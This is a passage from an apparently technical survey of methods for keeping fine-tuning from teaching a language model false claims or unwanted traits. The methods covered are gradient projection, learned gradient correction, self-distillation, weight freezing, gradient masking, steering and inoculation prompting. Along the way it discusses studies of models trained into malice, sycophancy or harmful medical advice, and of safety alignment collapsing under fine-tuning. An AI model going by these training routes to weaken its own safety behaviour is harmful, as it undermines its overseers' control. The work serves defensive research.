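Penman trained the module with two nested loops. The inner loop trains a new adapter on a set of documents with ordinary next-token training, while the module corrects each gradient. The outer loop tests the resulting model with questions about the documents and adjusts the module to improve the answers.

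The desired answers come from a teacher, which is the same base model (Qwen3-8B) with extra information in its prompt. The prompt contains the document, a statement that it is fictional and, where there is one, the corresponding real fact. Asked about an invented polymer, the teacher describes it but adds that it doesn't exist. The student, meaning the model with the new adapter, sees only the question. The outer loss is

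$$\mathcal L(\psi)=\sum_s\left[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{claim}}(\phi_s)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{locality}}(\phi_s)\right],$$

where $\psi$ stands for the module's parameters and $\phi_s$ for the adapter after a stretch $s$ of inner training. The claim term covers questions about the documents. The locality term covers unrelated questions, on which the student should answer as the base model would. Penman weighted them equally, with $\lambda=1$.

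Both terms use the reverse KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}})=\sum_y p_{\text{student}}(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(y)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)} .$$

Reverse KL becomes large when the student gives a substantial probability to something the teacher gives a very low probability, such as a plain statement that the polymer exists. Forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to answers that are likely under the teacher. A module trained with forward KL worked about as well, though its training was less stable.

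Each correction changes the adapter and so affects every later step, which means Penman's program has to differentiate the outer loss through the inner training. Doing this for hundreds of steps would take too much memory, so the program runs 20 inner steps without tracking derivatives, then repeats two stretches of three steps from saved copies of the adapter and differentiates through those. At first, each adapter trains for only 20 steps before the program replaces it, and this limit gradually rises to 300.

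The whole process took about 12 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. It used about 40,000 generated documents on 4,000 subjects and four larger collections of false documents from the research on negation neglect. The developer can then use the module on new documents without a teacher.

The table shows the percentage of answers that treated the false or invented content as untrue. The Sheeran and dentist runs lasted 656 steps and used about 10,000 documents on each claim, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Each of the other subjects had its own run of 20 steps on a handful of short texts.

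| Training | Ed Sheeran's Olympic win | Invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled as false | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Module for "fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Module for "planted as a safety test" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Distillation from the prompted teacher | 95% | 100% | – | – |

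The labelled documents average 9% across the four scenarios. Penman's abstract gives roughly 91% for the module, although the four results for the "fictional" version average 88%. Either figure is a very large improvement. Scores on TruthfulQA and on a test of graduate-level science stayed within measurement error of the base model's.

Only the Sheeran scenario directly tests whether the module protects a stored fact from contradiction, and it uses a single, absurd claim. The subjects in the other scenarios don't exist, so the model had no earlier beliefs about them to lose.

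In the Sheeran and dentist runs, Penman tested the model every five steps. Models trained without the module drifted towards the false claims, while models trained with it began rejecting them early and kept doing so. Penman describes this as persistence under further fine-tuning that pushes back towards the claim, but the false documents passed through the module for the entire run. The protection evidently lasts while the module is in use, but the test doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed it and kept training on the same documents.

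Penman's ablations, which removed parts of the design one at a time, are evidence about whether a fixed linear rule could do the same job. Training broke down when the module had only linear layers, averaged its inputs over the document, or couldn't use the adapter's current output. A module restricted to one learned direction per matrix trained well and scored 98% on Sheeran, but only 26% on the novelists. A single direction per matrix can therefore be enough for one large body of text, but it generalises poorly to new subjects. Longer inner runs were also essential. A module trained only on 20-step runs scored 32% on Sheeran and ruined the model's general abilities.

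The largest singular value of the finished adapters averaged 43, compared with 3.5 after ordinary training, and a single direction accounted for about 99% of the squared size of the weight change. This direction probably encodes that the documents are fiction. GRASP blocks the largest direction on the assumption that it is unwanted, so it might remove the protection. Capping the largest singular value at 3.35 during training hardly changed the results, so the module doesn't need such a large change to work.

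Penman tested the method only on LoRA adapters for one 8-billion-parameter model, and trained each version of the module once. A developer needs a new module for every base model, LoRA configuration and message. The module also stops working if the learning rate is lower than the one it was trained with, although the two long runs succeeded at a tenth of that rate, perhaps because they had over 30 times as many steps as the short ones.

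A forum poses a different problem, because the module treats everything in a document as fiction. A weightlifting post that defines "recomp" correctly and then repeats the rumour about muscle would teach the model that both are made up. Penman didn't test mixed documents or measure whether the model picked up their style.

The version for "planted as a safety test" taught the model to attribute the documents to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The model named that source in 79% of its answers rejecting the dentist and 10% of those rejecting Sheeran's win, and never on neutral questions. This suggests a better message for this purpose. A developer could try to train a module with the message "posters on this forum say so", which is true of both the slang and the rumours.

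Distillation from the prompted teacher did at least as well in the two scenarios where Penman tried it. This method trains the model on the documents and the teacher's answers together, so it doesn't need a module, but it does need new questions and answers for every subject. Penman estimated that the 74 short scenarios would have taken about 1,000 questions. For a single forum, distillation may well be cheaper than 190 GPU-hours, but the developer would have to know which claims to ask about.

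### Limits on how far predictions can move

Self-distillation constrains the model's predictions but lets the weights move in any direction that keeps those predictions intact. When a model learns new facts, it starts to get other questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used self-distillation to prevent this.

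Researchers asked Qwen2.5 1.5B simple questions, such as which country a place is in, 20 times each with different examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly, and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data. Accuracy on these reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. A model trained only on known facts finished at 96%.

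For self-distillation, Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts and kept a frozen copy as the teacher. They then trained on all the facts with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\tau\,\|\,p_\tau),$$

where $q_\tau$ and $p_\tau$ are the predictions of the teacher and the model, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply each favours its top choices. With $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.5$, accuracy on the held-out facts finished at 91%. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary training.

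The effect on a single prediction is easiest to work out at $\tau=1$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores is then $(p-y)+\lambda(p-q)$, where $y$ is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token. It reaches zero at

$$p=\frac{y+\lambda q}{1+\lambda}.$$

Training therefore pulls the model towards a mixture of the text and the teacher's prediction. If the teacher gives "fat" a probability of 2% after "when you stop lifting, muscle turns into", the target for "fat" is 51% at $\lambda=1$, compared with 100% in ordinary training. At the temperature that Kaplan and colleagues used, the target is about 63% if only two words are possible. So a model that fits the forum text well will still repeat the rumour.

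A stronger penalty could prevent this. At $\lambda=2$ and $\tau=1$, the target for "fat" would fall to 35%, while another word that the teacher gave 90% would keep 60%. But the same calculation applies to "natty" and every other word the teacher didn't expect, so the penalty would also make the slang harder to learn. Kaplan and colleagues saw this trade-off with a weight of 1.5, which reduced forgetting but made the model learn new facts much more slowly.

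Their success criteria also differ from the forum developer's, because the new facts were true and learning them was part of the goal. The experiment shows that self-distillation can protect facts the training text doesn't mention, but it provides no evidence that self-distillation can protect facts the text contradicts.

Limiting the weights worked less well than limiting the predictions. Stronger weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, left accuracy on the held-out facts at 80%. A penalty on the distance from an earlier copy of the model gave 81%, and LoRA gave 83%. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes more heavily in weights that matter for old data, also gave 83%. A stronger version reached 87%, but the model learned only 44% of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test gradient projection. Unlike those penalties, it depends on the direction of a change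 and not just its size or the importance of individual weights, so their results don't rule it out.

The benefit carried over to more realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with model answers. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary training, compared with 1.7 points with self-distillation. Both versions followed instructions about equally well, according to grades from a larger model. However, the fact test had only 229 questions, and accuracy after ordinary training was just 2.6 points below its starting value.

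### Freezing weights when new facts are unwanted

A developer who wants the model to learn no new facts can train only some of its weights. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. According to earlier research, the feed-forward layers store much of the model's factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues froze one kind of layer and trained the other.

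| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Known facts held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Part of the feed-forward layers (gate and up matrices) | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but almost no new facts, and it kept nearly everything it knew. Forgetting depended on how many new facts the model learned, regardless of which weights the researchers trained. In the Alpaca test, attention-only training gave the best protection, with a loss of 0.9 points, but the model's answers won only 47.2% of comparisons, compared with 50.5% after ordinary training and 38.8% before any training.

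This looks like the division a forum's developer wants, although training all the attention weights no longer prevented forgetting in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. To prevent it, training had to be restricted to one type of attention matrix, such as the matrices that produce the keys. It is also unclear which side of the division slang would fall on. A model that learns that "natty" means free of steroids has stored an association between a word and a description, much as it stores the association between a city and a country, so freezing might block both.

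### Why learning one fact damages another

Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations for the forgetting. The model might learn to answer confidently even when it lacks the relevant fact. It might run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations.

In one experiment, a model learned that invented places lay in real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of the new facts in both cases. With a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers. If the damage came from a habit of confident answering or a lack of capacity, it should have been similar in both cases.

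They also made names of intermediate realism by replacing one or two pieces with random ones. With 10,000 facts, the loss was 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the intermediate names, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. The more similar the names were to real cities inside the model before any training, the larger the loss. Replacing real countries with random labels barely changed the loss, so what the model learned about each place made little difference.

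They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has a key vector $k$ and each answer an output vector $u$. Training on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the memory matrix by $\eta(u_a-\bar u)k_j^{\top}$, where $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The score of answer $y$ for an older subject $h$ then changes by

$$\eta\,\big(u_y\cdot(u_a-\bar u)\big)\,(k_j\cdot k_h).$$

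Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises its score for Greece as the location of Milan if the two names have similar keys. If the keys are perpendicular, the fact about Milan doesn't change.

This account supports projection more than the view that projection is the wrong constraint. Gradient Projection Memory removes the part of $k_j$ that lies in the space of stored keys, which makes the last factor zero for every protected subject. This would make Bergadena harder to learn, since much of its key lies in that space. For the forum this is an advantage, because a false claim about muscle has almost the same key as the true one, so projection would block nearly all of the false claim's update. But Gradient Projection Memory protected facts poorly in the two fine-tuning comparisons that included it, so the simple model must leave out something important.

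In another of their tests, applying the distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position reduced forgetting from about 10 points to 3, matching the full penalty. Applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. Preserving the relative scores of plausible answers therefore seems to matter most, which favours reference directions based on the margin between a true answer and its likely alternatives.

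### Confining text to removable weights

Projection discards the part of an update that it blocks, whereas gradient routing sends that part to weights that the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplied gradients by a mask that depended on the text, so that training on chosen words or documents changed mainly a chosen part of the network.

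They first trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. They added neurons to some layers and used the masks to direct learning from selected words in the forest stories into these neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons, then repaired the damage with a short round of training on the other stories.

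When Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the forest stories, their method removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than training a new model without the labelled ones did. They think the likely reason is an effect they call absorption. The extra neurons learn to predict forest words from the labelled stories, which also helps them predict the unlabelled ones. Once these neurons make "tree" a likely prediction, the rest of the network has little left to learn. Preventative steering, which supplies an unwanted trait through a model's activations during training, relies on a similar effect. Cloud and colleagues' method also made the model perform worse on the other stories, and the drop grew with the amount of text routed.

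In a larger test, they trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief retraining on web text and then on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above the original on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the virology figure, so the neurons had learned more than how to predict those tokens.

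*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called Selective Gradient Masking. Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole network but updates only the removable weights. For some of the wanted text, the program sets the removable weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the model as usual. The original method masks the gradients of activations, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. Selective Gradient Masking instead computes every gradient normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero. This last step is a projection whose protected directions depend on the text's label.

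Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. With up to 40% unlabelled, it retained 0.5 to 2% of what it would normally have learned from the unlabelled text. Larger models retained a smaller share, which is encouraging, although the largest tested was tiny by current standards.

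They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They compared masking with a weak filter that left out biology articles and a strict one that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. On general subjects, the masked model performed like an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation (they also report 6%). On neighbouring subjects, the equivalent reduction was 38% for masking, 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one.

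The removal was also hard to reverse. Restoring the original performance took 350 steps of further training on biology, the same number as after strict filtering. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning method needed only 50 steps.

All of these models were trained from scratch, while a forum's developer starts with a finished one. The developer could perhaps train two LoRA adapters, one on the false claims and one on everything else, and then delete the first. To do this, the developer would have to identify most of the false claims before training. Missing some would be acceptable only if absorption worked as well for rumours as for Spanish, which seems unlikely because a false sentence about muscle uses nearly the same words as a true one, while Spanish and English use different words. The removable adapter might also absorb true statements about muscle,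 and the 38% penalty on subjects close to biology suggests this risk is real.

### Dropping part of the finished update

A developer can also let the model train normally and then undo some of the changes to its weights. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, tried this with five absurd stories, including one in which mammals come from Uranus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on Alpaca and mixed in 200 rewordings of a story. The model retained the story 10,000 steps after the last rewording, so ordinary further training is a slow way to remove such a claim.

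Their remedy compares the weights every 500 steps with those from 500 steps earlier, keeps the largest 15% of the changes and resets the rest. At the end of training, it applies the same selection to the total change. The model's accuracy on the keywords of the false story fell almost to zero, while its performance on Alpaca barely declined. This held whether the story appeared once every 800 steps or about once every 25 steps (2% of the training examples, at two examples per step).

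The method probably works because the story was rare and mostly unrelated to the main task. The updates from the story and from Alpaca had a cosine similarity of 0.003, so the story depended mostly on weights that the main task changed very little. Those weights were likely to fall below the cutoff.

One year later, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, did the opposite and dropped the largest changes. They wanted to keep a new text in the model's memory but stop it from affecting other answers. After learning a story in which the colour of joy is vermilion, for example, a model also began to describe polluted water and human skin as vermilion. They measured this spread, which they call priming, as

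$$S_{\text{prime}}=\mathbb E_{c}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid c)}\right],$$

where $c$ runs over unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". Across 1,320 texts, priming was strongest when the model had found the keyword surprising before training, usually with a probability below one in a thousand. Three exposures, 20 steps apart, were enough to produce this pattern.

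Resetting the largest 8% of the weight changes after 20 steps of training reduced the priming score by a median of 96% in Google's PaLM 2. The model still remembered the text, and its predictions on Wikipedia didn't get worse. Two other models gave similar results. Resetting only 4% of the changes had a mild effect in PaLM 2. The researchers don't know why the method works. Rewriting the texts to lead up to the surprising word more gradually also reduced priming, by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models.

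Keeping the largest changes erased a false story in 2024, and dropping them preserved a text in 2025. The two rules seem to contradict each other, probably because the texts appeared at different frequencies. In the 2025 experiments, the text was in every batch for 20 steps, so it accounted for many of the largest changes. Keeping only the largest 15% there preserved both the text and its spread. In the 2024 experiments, the story was rare, and hundreds of steps on other data outweighed it.

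Neither rule requires labels, an advantage over most of the alternatives. But both select changes by size, which reflects how frequent and surprising the text is, not whether it is true. If the developer keeps the largest changes, the model may not learn a rumour that appears once in a thousand posts, or any equally rare slang, but it would probably still learn a rumour that half the forum repeats. Dropping the largest changes might stop the rumour about muscle from affecting answers about bone or skin, but the model would still learn the rumour.

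### The alternatives compared with projection

The "still learned" column describes what each method would probably let through on a forum that mixes slang, true claims and false ones.

| Method | What the developer must label | What it constrains | What is still learned | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection against trusted facts | A small set of checked facts | Movement along the reference directions | Slang, and false claims whose gradients don't overlap with the trusted facts | Extra gradient calculations; about 60% more training time in one experiment |
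| Epistemic Goggles | Documents to treat as fiction | The gradient, through a learned correction | The content of those documents, all of it as fiction | About 190 GPU-hours per module |
| Self-distillation | Known facts for training the teacher | Drift in the model's predictions | New facts, true or false | A second model's predictions at every step |
| Freezing weights | Nothing | Which weights can change | Format and few new facts; slang uncertain | Somewhat weaker learning of the task |
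| Selective Gradient Masking | Most of the unwanted text and some of the wanted text | Which weights each text can change | Whatever remains after deletion of the removable weights | Training from scratch; 5–6% of computation on general subjects, 38% on neighbouring ones |
| Keeping the largest 15% of changes | Nothing | The number of weights that change | Frequent patterns, including popular rumours | A saved copy of the weights |
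| Dropping the largest 8% of changes | Nothing | The largest weight changes | The text itself, with less effect on other answers | A saved copy of the weights |

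## Whether the protection lasts through training

Gradient projection guarantees that one small step leaves the protected quantity unchanged to first order. Researchers disagree about what happens over thousands of steps. Supporters rely heavily on the one-step guarantee. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, restricts each update to the null space of the original model's layer inputs on general text, and concludes that such updates do not degrade the model's general abilities. Critics reply that a text that rewards a claim does so at every step, so training will eventually teach the claim through whatever changes the projection still allows.

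### Goodfire's objection

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, makes the critics' case in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). In its example, training a model on many texts in which it does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate improves its arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, and measures how far the gradient points along each one. A developer could then try to subtract the pirate directions from the gradient and keep the arithmetic, but Goodfire says this "fights against gradient descent and the model routes around the projection".

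Projection against a predetermined direction will eventually fail if the model needs to learn the concept to fit the data. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, explains why in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, using pirate speech as an example. Components that support pirate speech exist all over the model, so if the developer blocks the gradient halfway through the network, training uses the later ones. His colleague Dan Balsam adds that the next training example pushes in the same unwanted direction again. They prefer methods that change what the data rewards, to remove that push.

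The essay offers no experiment to support this. It shows one gradient broken down into concepts, but not a model trained with the pirate directions removed. It does report that another method reduced hallucinations by rewarding the model according to a probe running on a frozen copy of it. That method kept working over billions of tokens of training, which suggests that training doesn't defeat every intervention, but the result doesn't test projection. In a forum discussion, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, one commenter applies the objection to Goodfire's own approach, arguing that unless researchers can identify every component of the gradient, choosing among the known ones will move the learning into the others.

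Goodfire's later work only partly fills the gap. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested four alternatives to projection: changing the reward, steering the activations, adding prompts and filtering the data. They worked mainly with preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They argue that a fixed intervention, such as steering at one layer, gives the model an incentive to counteract it. But their preferred methods also had trouble with behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. The best method reliably reduced only one of four such behaviours, the invention of links to sensitive resources.

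### How a model can learn a claim that the projection blocks

Suppose two layers contribute equally to a model's score for a false answer, $s=w_1+w_2$, and training pushes the score from 0 to 1. If the developer blocks changes to $w_1$, training can still raise the score to 1 by changing $w_2$ alone, but it takes twice as long. With 100 such layers, blocking one would slow learning by only 1%.

This is the situation McGrath describes, but a reference computed from a trusted fact is harder to bypass because it has an entry for every trained weight that affects the answer, in both early and late layers. In the example, the gradient of $s$ is $(1,1)$, and blocking that direction stops the score from changing. The protection is weaker for questions that the trusted set doesn't contain.

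Add a third weight, and let the false answer's score be $s_A=w_1+w_2$ on a trusted question and $s_B=w_2+w_3$ in a forum post that words the claim differently. All the weights start at zero, and training on the post raises $s_B$ to 1. Ordinary training ends at $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which also raises $s_A$ to $\tfrac12$. With projection against $f=(1,1,0)$, each step moves the weights along

$$(0,1,1)-\tfrac12(1,1,0)=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1),$$

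and training ends at $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. There $s_A=0$ and $s_B=1$. Training takes a third longer, the trusted question shows perfect protection, and the model has fully learned the false claim in the forum's wording. The scores here are linear in the weights, so neither curvature nor an outdated reference can explain the failure.

Learning the claim in another form can be harmless. The model could learn to predict "fat" only in text that reads like a weightlifting forum, and still answer correctly when someone asks about physiology. But it could instead learn to use the claim everywhere except in the trusted questions. Both outcomes would satisfy the projection and lower the loss on the posts, and nothing in the method favours the harmless one.

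Experiments on small networks support the idea that training can reach the same result in many ways. Gur-Ari (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that gradients lie mostly in a few directions of high curvature, about as many as there are classes in the dataset. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed these dominant directions from every update. The training loss fell as it had before, whereas updates restricted to the dominant directions did not reduce it further.

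Blocking can still work if it covers enough of the directions that are useful for learning. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024), a network trained about as well when confined to either of two small subspaces, but it couldn't learn when confined to a third, called the bulk. These experiments measured the overall loss, not particular facts. They suggest that whether blocking works depends less on how many directions a developer blocks than on whether any useful ones remain.

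### References that go out of date

Even a well-chosen reference may stop matching what it should protect as the model trains. *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) tracked the eight leading gradient directions in several attention matrices while Llama 3 8B trained on mathematics, and found that they varied noticeably within 50 steps. These directions came from the training gradient, and the gradients of trusted facts may change more slowly, but 50 steps is a tiny part of a long run.

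*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) goes further and calls orthogonality to safety-critical directions "structurally unstable". Fine-tuning may start out orthogonal to these directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss gradually bends the path towards them. The paper derives a loss of safety that grows with the fourth power of training time. A simple model gives the same power. If curvature produces a constant acceleration $a$ along a sensitive direction, the weights move a distance of $\tfrac12at^2$ in time $t$. Where the safety loss has curvature $\kappa$, it rises by

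$$\tfrac12\kappa\left(\tfrac12at^2\right)^2=\tfrac18\kappa a^2t^4,$$

so training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage.

The argument applies most strongly to methods that check only whether training starts in a safe direction. Projecting every update also removes training's bend toward the sensitive directions, as long as those directions stay the same. If they rotate, a fixed reference no longer covers them. The argument applies less to null-space methods, because their guarantee holds for steps of any size, though only for the main directions of the stored inputs.

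Conflict-only projection may also let some damage through, because visible conflict at the start of training is a poor guide to later damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) selected harmless training examples by how much their gradients conflicted with safety. The most conflicting examples, the least conflicting ones and a random selection all weakened the model's safety to a similar degree.

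### Removing a trait's direction from the gradient

In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one missing from the essay. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 4,681 chat examples with malicious answers. They represented malice with a persona vector, the difference between the model's average activations on malicious and harmless answers. During training, they removed the gradient's component along this vector at the output of all 28 layers, for every token. In other runs, they kept the component but forced its sign.

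The table shows the results after one pass over the data, or 147 updates. A judge model scored both maliciousness and coherence from 0 to 100.

| Gradient component along the persona vector | Maliciousness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 | 81.8 |
| Forced to strengthen the trait | 96.1 | 31.0 |

Goodfire had predicted that projection would fail eventually, but here removing the component made almost no difference even in a short run. McGrath's explanation can't fully explain this, because the researchers had blocked the vector in the later layers too. Other directions may produce the same behaviour, or changes to other weights may still move the activations along the persona vector. AdamW may also have reintroduced some of the blocked component.

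The persona vector also accounted for very little of the gradient. At layer 20, their average cosine similarity was 0.012. If every token had that similarity, projection would remove only about 0.015% of the gradient's squared length at that layer.

This is strong evidence against projecting out a direction just because it represents an unwanted concept in the activations, but weaker evidence against projection with trusted facts. A persona vector describes what the model represents while it answers, whereas a fact's gradient shows which weight changes would alter a particular answer. The experiment also didn't hold any answers constant, so the guarantee that supporters rely on didn't apply.

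The researchers reversed the component so that it always weakened the trait, which worked at first. Over three passes, the training loss fell to 2.03 but then climbed to 7.61, and the model's answers became incoherent. The reversed component kept pushing the activations further along the vector even after the trait had gone.

### How preventative steering reverses the signal

Preventative steering can reverse the signal without forcing it. Grant and colleagues added a multiple of the persona vector $v$ to the activations at layer 20,

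$$\tilde h=h+\varepsilon v,$$

and took it away after training. Without the vector, the gradient pushed the model towards the trait, with an average cosine similarity of 0.012. At $\varepsilon=2$, the similarity was $-0.021$, so training pushed the model away from it.

The reversal follows from the chain rule. Changing $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by the sum of the activation gradients' components along $v$:

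$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}=\sum_t \nabla_{h_t}L\cdot v .$$

At low strengths, the vector helps the model predict the malicious answers, and the loss falls, reaching its minimum at about $\varepsilon=0.75$. Beyond that, the vector supplies more of the trait than is needed to fit the data, so the model can lower its loss by producing less of the trait. The push to produce less weakens as the model adjusts. Over three passes, the similarity went from $-0.023$ to $-0.004$ and the activations settled, which they did not do in the runs with a forced sign.

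The protection appeared early and then held steady. After three passes on the most malicious data, the score was 33.3, compared with 91.7 after ordinary training, and at $\varepsilon=9$ it was 2.8. In one-pass runs, removing the gradient's component along the persona vector while steering raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2. That was still far below the score without steering, so the reversal explains only part of the protection.

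Inoculation prompting, a related method, adds an instruction during training that tells the model to show the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction afterwards. It lowered the score to 1.2 after one pass, and removing the gradient component hardly changed this (1.1), so it protects the model in some other way. The instruction may already account for the malicious answers, leaving less for the model to learn in its weights.

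Steering also blocked some harmless learning. When every training answer was in capital letters, the model trained without steering wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% for the model with steering at $\varepsilon=2$. Steering might also block much of a forum's slang that a developer wants the model to learn.

It is also unclear whether steering can protect facts. The trait closest to factual belief that Grant and colleagues tested was a tendency to hallucinate. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering reduced this tendency only from 99.3 to 86.0, even though it strongly reversed the gradient. A belief about muscle is also much narrower than a general tendency to invent things, and a developer would need a separate vector for each rumour.

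### Protecting a few examples instead of a general behaviour

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to using a trusted set. It compares seven ways of using a small set of good examples to stop a model from generalising in unwanted ways. One method projects the training gradient to be orthogonal to the gradient on the good examples. Others mix the examples into the training data or penalise changes in the model's predictions on them, measured by KL divergence.

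One test trained Qwen3 8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to protect its behaviour on other subjects. Mixing those examples into the training data didn't help and slightly reduced the model's general alignment. Giving them more weight did help, but the model learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and a form of preference training gave the best compromise, ahead of projection. Longer training with the KL penalty improved the result further.

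Projection did better in the other test. Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which users proposed answers that were always correct. The model became better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong. The protective examples showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Projection best combined mathematical skill with resistance to agreeing with wrong answers, but the results varied widely across six runs, so its lead may be due to chance.

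The researchers describe the failure of mixed data as overfitting to the protective examples, meaning that the model behaves well on those and badly elsewhere. They reproduced this in a simpler task. They first trained Gemma to assign colours to points depending on a trigger word, which it learned to do with perfect accuracy. They then trained it on reversed colours for words naming positive emotions, and its accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding examples with one food word restored the right colours for that word, but not for other foods.

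More trigger words produced wider recovery, though the amount varied by category. Words for negative emotions, the closest in meaning to the changed category, recovered most slowly. These runs mixed the examples into the training data rather than projecting against them, so they don't show directly how projection would fail. But projection fails in the same way in the three-weight example, where it preserves the answer to the protected question but not the answer to its neighbour.

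The KL penalty can also repair a fact that has already changed, whereas projection only prevents further change. This difference could matter more in longer runs, as small errors build up. But the penalty covers only the examples it is computed on, so it can also leave neighbouring facts unprotected.

### Long runs on wrong labels

*Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* (Mai, 2026) trained image classifiers long enough that they could memorise wrong labels. Its method, OrthoGrad, uses the ordinary projection formula to remove the gradient's component along the current weights, then rescales the result to the gradient's original length and passes it to Adam. Mai reasoned that the current weights represent what training has already reinforced, so blocking updates in that direction might discourage further memorisation.

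OrthoGrad raised a small convolutional network's test accuracy from 52.2% to 69.0% after 400 passes through 500 handwritten digits, 30% of them wrongly labelled. The network's accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones, fell from 96.8% to 71.2%. A larger network trained on 5,000 colour photographs with 20% wrong labels did not benefit in the same way. Mai found that OrthoGrad sometimes changed the course of training, but the network eventually memorised the wrong labels with or without it.

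OrthoGrad takes its reference from the current weights at every step, so an outdated reference can't explain this failure. But the weights don't indicate which labels are true. The projection mainly limits how fast the weights grow, and the network can still learn a wrong label in any other direction. With 48,000 digits, the gradients were already almost orthogonal to the weights, so the projection removed little. The study shows that blocking one direction may not stop memorisation over a long run, but it doesn't test a reference that contains information about the truth.

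### How well the replies hold up

Recomputing the reference deals with gradients that have gone out of date. Sun and colleagues preserved factual accuracy when they recomputed the reference every five steps, but not when they computed it only once. Recomputing can't fix the three-weight example, where the trusted question's gradient never changes and only protecting more questions would help.

A larger protected subspace can cover more questions but leaves less room to learn. Farajtabar and colleagues note that full protection needs one direction for every output of every stored example, but found that fewer were enough in practice. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 300 facts with one-word answers would need 30 million directions, about as many as there are weights in some LoRA adapters. Protecting only the margin between the true answer and one rival cuts this to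 300, but leaves the margins over all other false answers unprotected. Paraphrases of the same fact are the most useful addition, since their gradients probably overlap and a modest number might cover most wordings.

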